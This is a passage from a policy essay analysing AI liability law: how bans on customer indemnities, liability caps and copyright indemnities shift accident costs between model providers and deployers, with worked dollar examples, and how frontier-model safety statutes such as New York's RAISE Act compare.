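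The rule works best on a customer indemnity from a solvent deployer. The start-up still covers its own $800,000 share, but the provider now has $1,200,000 at stake. If the $20,000 test cuts the chance of an accident by six percentage points, as before, it saves the provider $72,000 on average, compared with nothing without the rule.

The rule reduces what the start-up owes from $2,000,000 to $800,000, but if the start-up has only $500,000, it can pay no more than that either way. The rule affects the provider only if the deployer can pay more than its own share.

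The rule also applies only if a firm is found negligent. Under the EU directive, and for some claims under the AI LEAD Act, a patient can win by proving that the product was defective, without proving negligence. A customer indemnity for that kind of liability would still be enforceable, and the start-up would have to pay the full $2,000,000 for a defect in another firm's model. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover defects in a firm's own product as well as its negligence.

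The rule doesn't cover a liability cap, because a cap isn't a promise to pay for anything. With the cap in place, if the patient sues the start-up, the start-up recovers $60,000 from the provider instead of $1,200,000. A provider could give up its customer indemnity, keep the cap and still avoid most of the loss whenever victims sue the deployer. Disclaimers have the same effect, and a requirement that the start-up buy insurance covering the provider might too.

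A better rule would stop any clause from reducing what a firm pays for an outsider's injury below its share of the fault. The provider would then owe $1,200,000 whichever firm the patient sued. Contracts could still cap liability for the start-up's own business losses, such as profits it loses while the model is down, because the start-up agreed to those terms and can take them into account when it chooses a model.

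The copyright indemnity mostly survives, which is fortunate because it usually moves the loss towards the firm that chose the training data. A company can infringe copyright without being negligent, so a court might decide that the rule doesn't apply and leave the provider paying $2,000,000. If the court instead treated the start-up's failure to review the output as negligence, the start-up would lose $800,000 of its cover. That ruling may not improve safety much, since providers already use contract conditions to deny cover to many careless customers, and it would give providers another argument for refusing to pay.

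### Proof, prices and small firms

An imaginary jury set the 60% and 40% shares in this example. Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most AI cases, but accepts that it still has gaps in dividing shares among many firms and proving fault inside an opaque model. Hilbert traces the choices people made at each stage, from the model's training objective to monitoring after release, and bases each party's responsibility on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. A court could use this method to decide which choices to examine, but not to decide whether the provider's share should be 60% or 40%.

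Colorado requires developers to keep version numbers and change logs for three years or more, so a court could at least find out which version of a tool made a decision. The EU directive lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. But that presumption doesn't help a start-up recover money from its model provider. A construction-style rule would need something similar for claims between firms, such as the shifted burden of proof in some energy contracts.

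Arguing over fault is expensive but, based on the original accident model, may be worth the cost. The expected total was $95,000 with a full customer indemnity. If each firm pays for its own fault and both take care, the total is $55,000 plus the cost of disputes. The chance of an accident is then 2%, so disputes would have to cost more than $2,000,000 per accident to cancel the $40,000 saving, which is unlikely when the loss is $1,000,000.

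The case for the rule is weaker if the firms have agreed on a full provider indemnity, which has an expected total of $60,000. If disputes cost more than $250,000 per accident, the full indemnity would be cheaper than dividing the fault. Lawmakers who void customer indemnities for the provider's negligence should therefore be more hesitant to void provider indemnities.

Providers would probably raise their prices if they had to bear more losses, but that needn't make customers worse off. In the same model, a deployer that has given a full indemnity expects to spend $95,000 on review and losses. Suppose the indemnity becomes void and the provider raises its price by $40,000 to cover testing and all the remaining risk. The deployer then pays that increase plus $15,000 for review, a total of $55,000, which is $40,000 less than before. Low-risk customers such as the shoe shop might still overpay.

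There is little evidence about actual costs. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The Chamber also asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The request is reasonable, but it concerns disclosure and human review rather than the ban on indemnities.

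Small firms could lose protection they value. An employer with ten staff might pay extra for a hiring tool whose developer covers every discrimination claim, including those caused partly by the employer's own mistakes. Colorado's law forbids that arrangement. The employer can still buy insurance, but insurers have been adding AI exclusions to their policies.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that contracts are the best way for firms to divide foreseeable risks between them, and that an AI company could offer a florist much more generous cover than a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. Those terms could ban contracts that make customers pay for the provider's negligence, while still allowing useful provider indemnities. But the proposal would shield participating AI companies from ordinary injury lawsuits. The contracts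 could promise to compensate bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the amount.

### Safety rules instead of liability

Some critics of these laws would prefer to regulate safety directly. The final version of New York's RAISE Act makes large frontier developers publish and follow a framework for managing risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, provides for licensed outside organisations to assess how the largest developers control catastrophic risks. An indemnity can't transfer the duty to comply with rules like these. The rules also apply before anyone is hurt, so they can work even if victims never find out whose model harmed them.

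They are also better suited to the largest harms. Hyperdimensional's essay accepts that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

Safety rules can also put duties on the wrong firm. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025), law professor Martin Ebers objected that the 2025 version of New York's Act overrode contracts and put every duty on the developer, although the companies that adapt and use a model can better judge the risks in their own setting. Ebers preferred rules that cover the whole chain and are based on who can avoid harm at the lowest cost. The game that Laufer and colleagues analysed partly supports this, since duties on both firms made the product safer than a weak duty on the deployer alone. But the criticism is less persuasive for dangers that originate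 in the model, such as an ability to help design weapons, because a hospital or bank using the model can do little about them.

The new frontier rules leave most everyday accidents to liability and contracts. The Frontier Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that injures one patient falls far below those thresholds. Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed a duty of care, a risk management programme and impact assessments on ordinary high-stakes uses such as hiring, but according to Ogletree Deakins, its replacement dropped all three. Developers' incentive to be careful therefore now depends more on the ban on indemnities.
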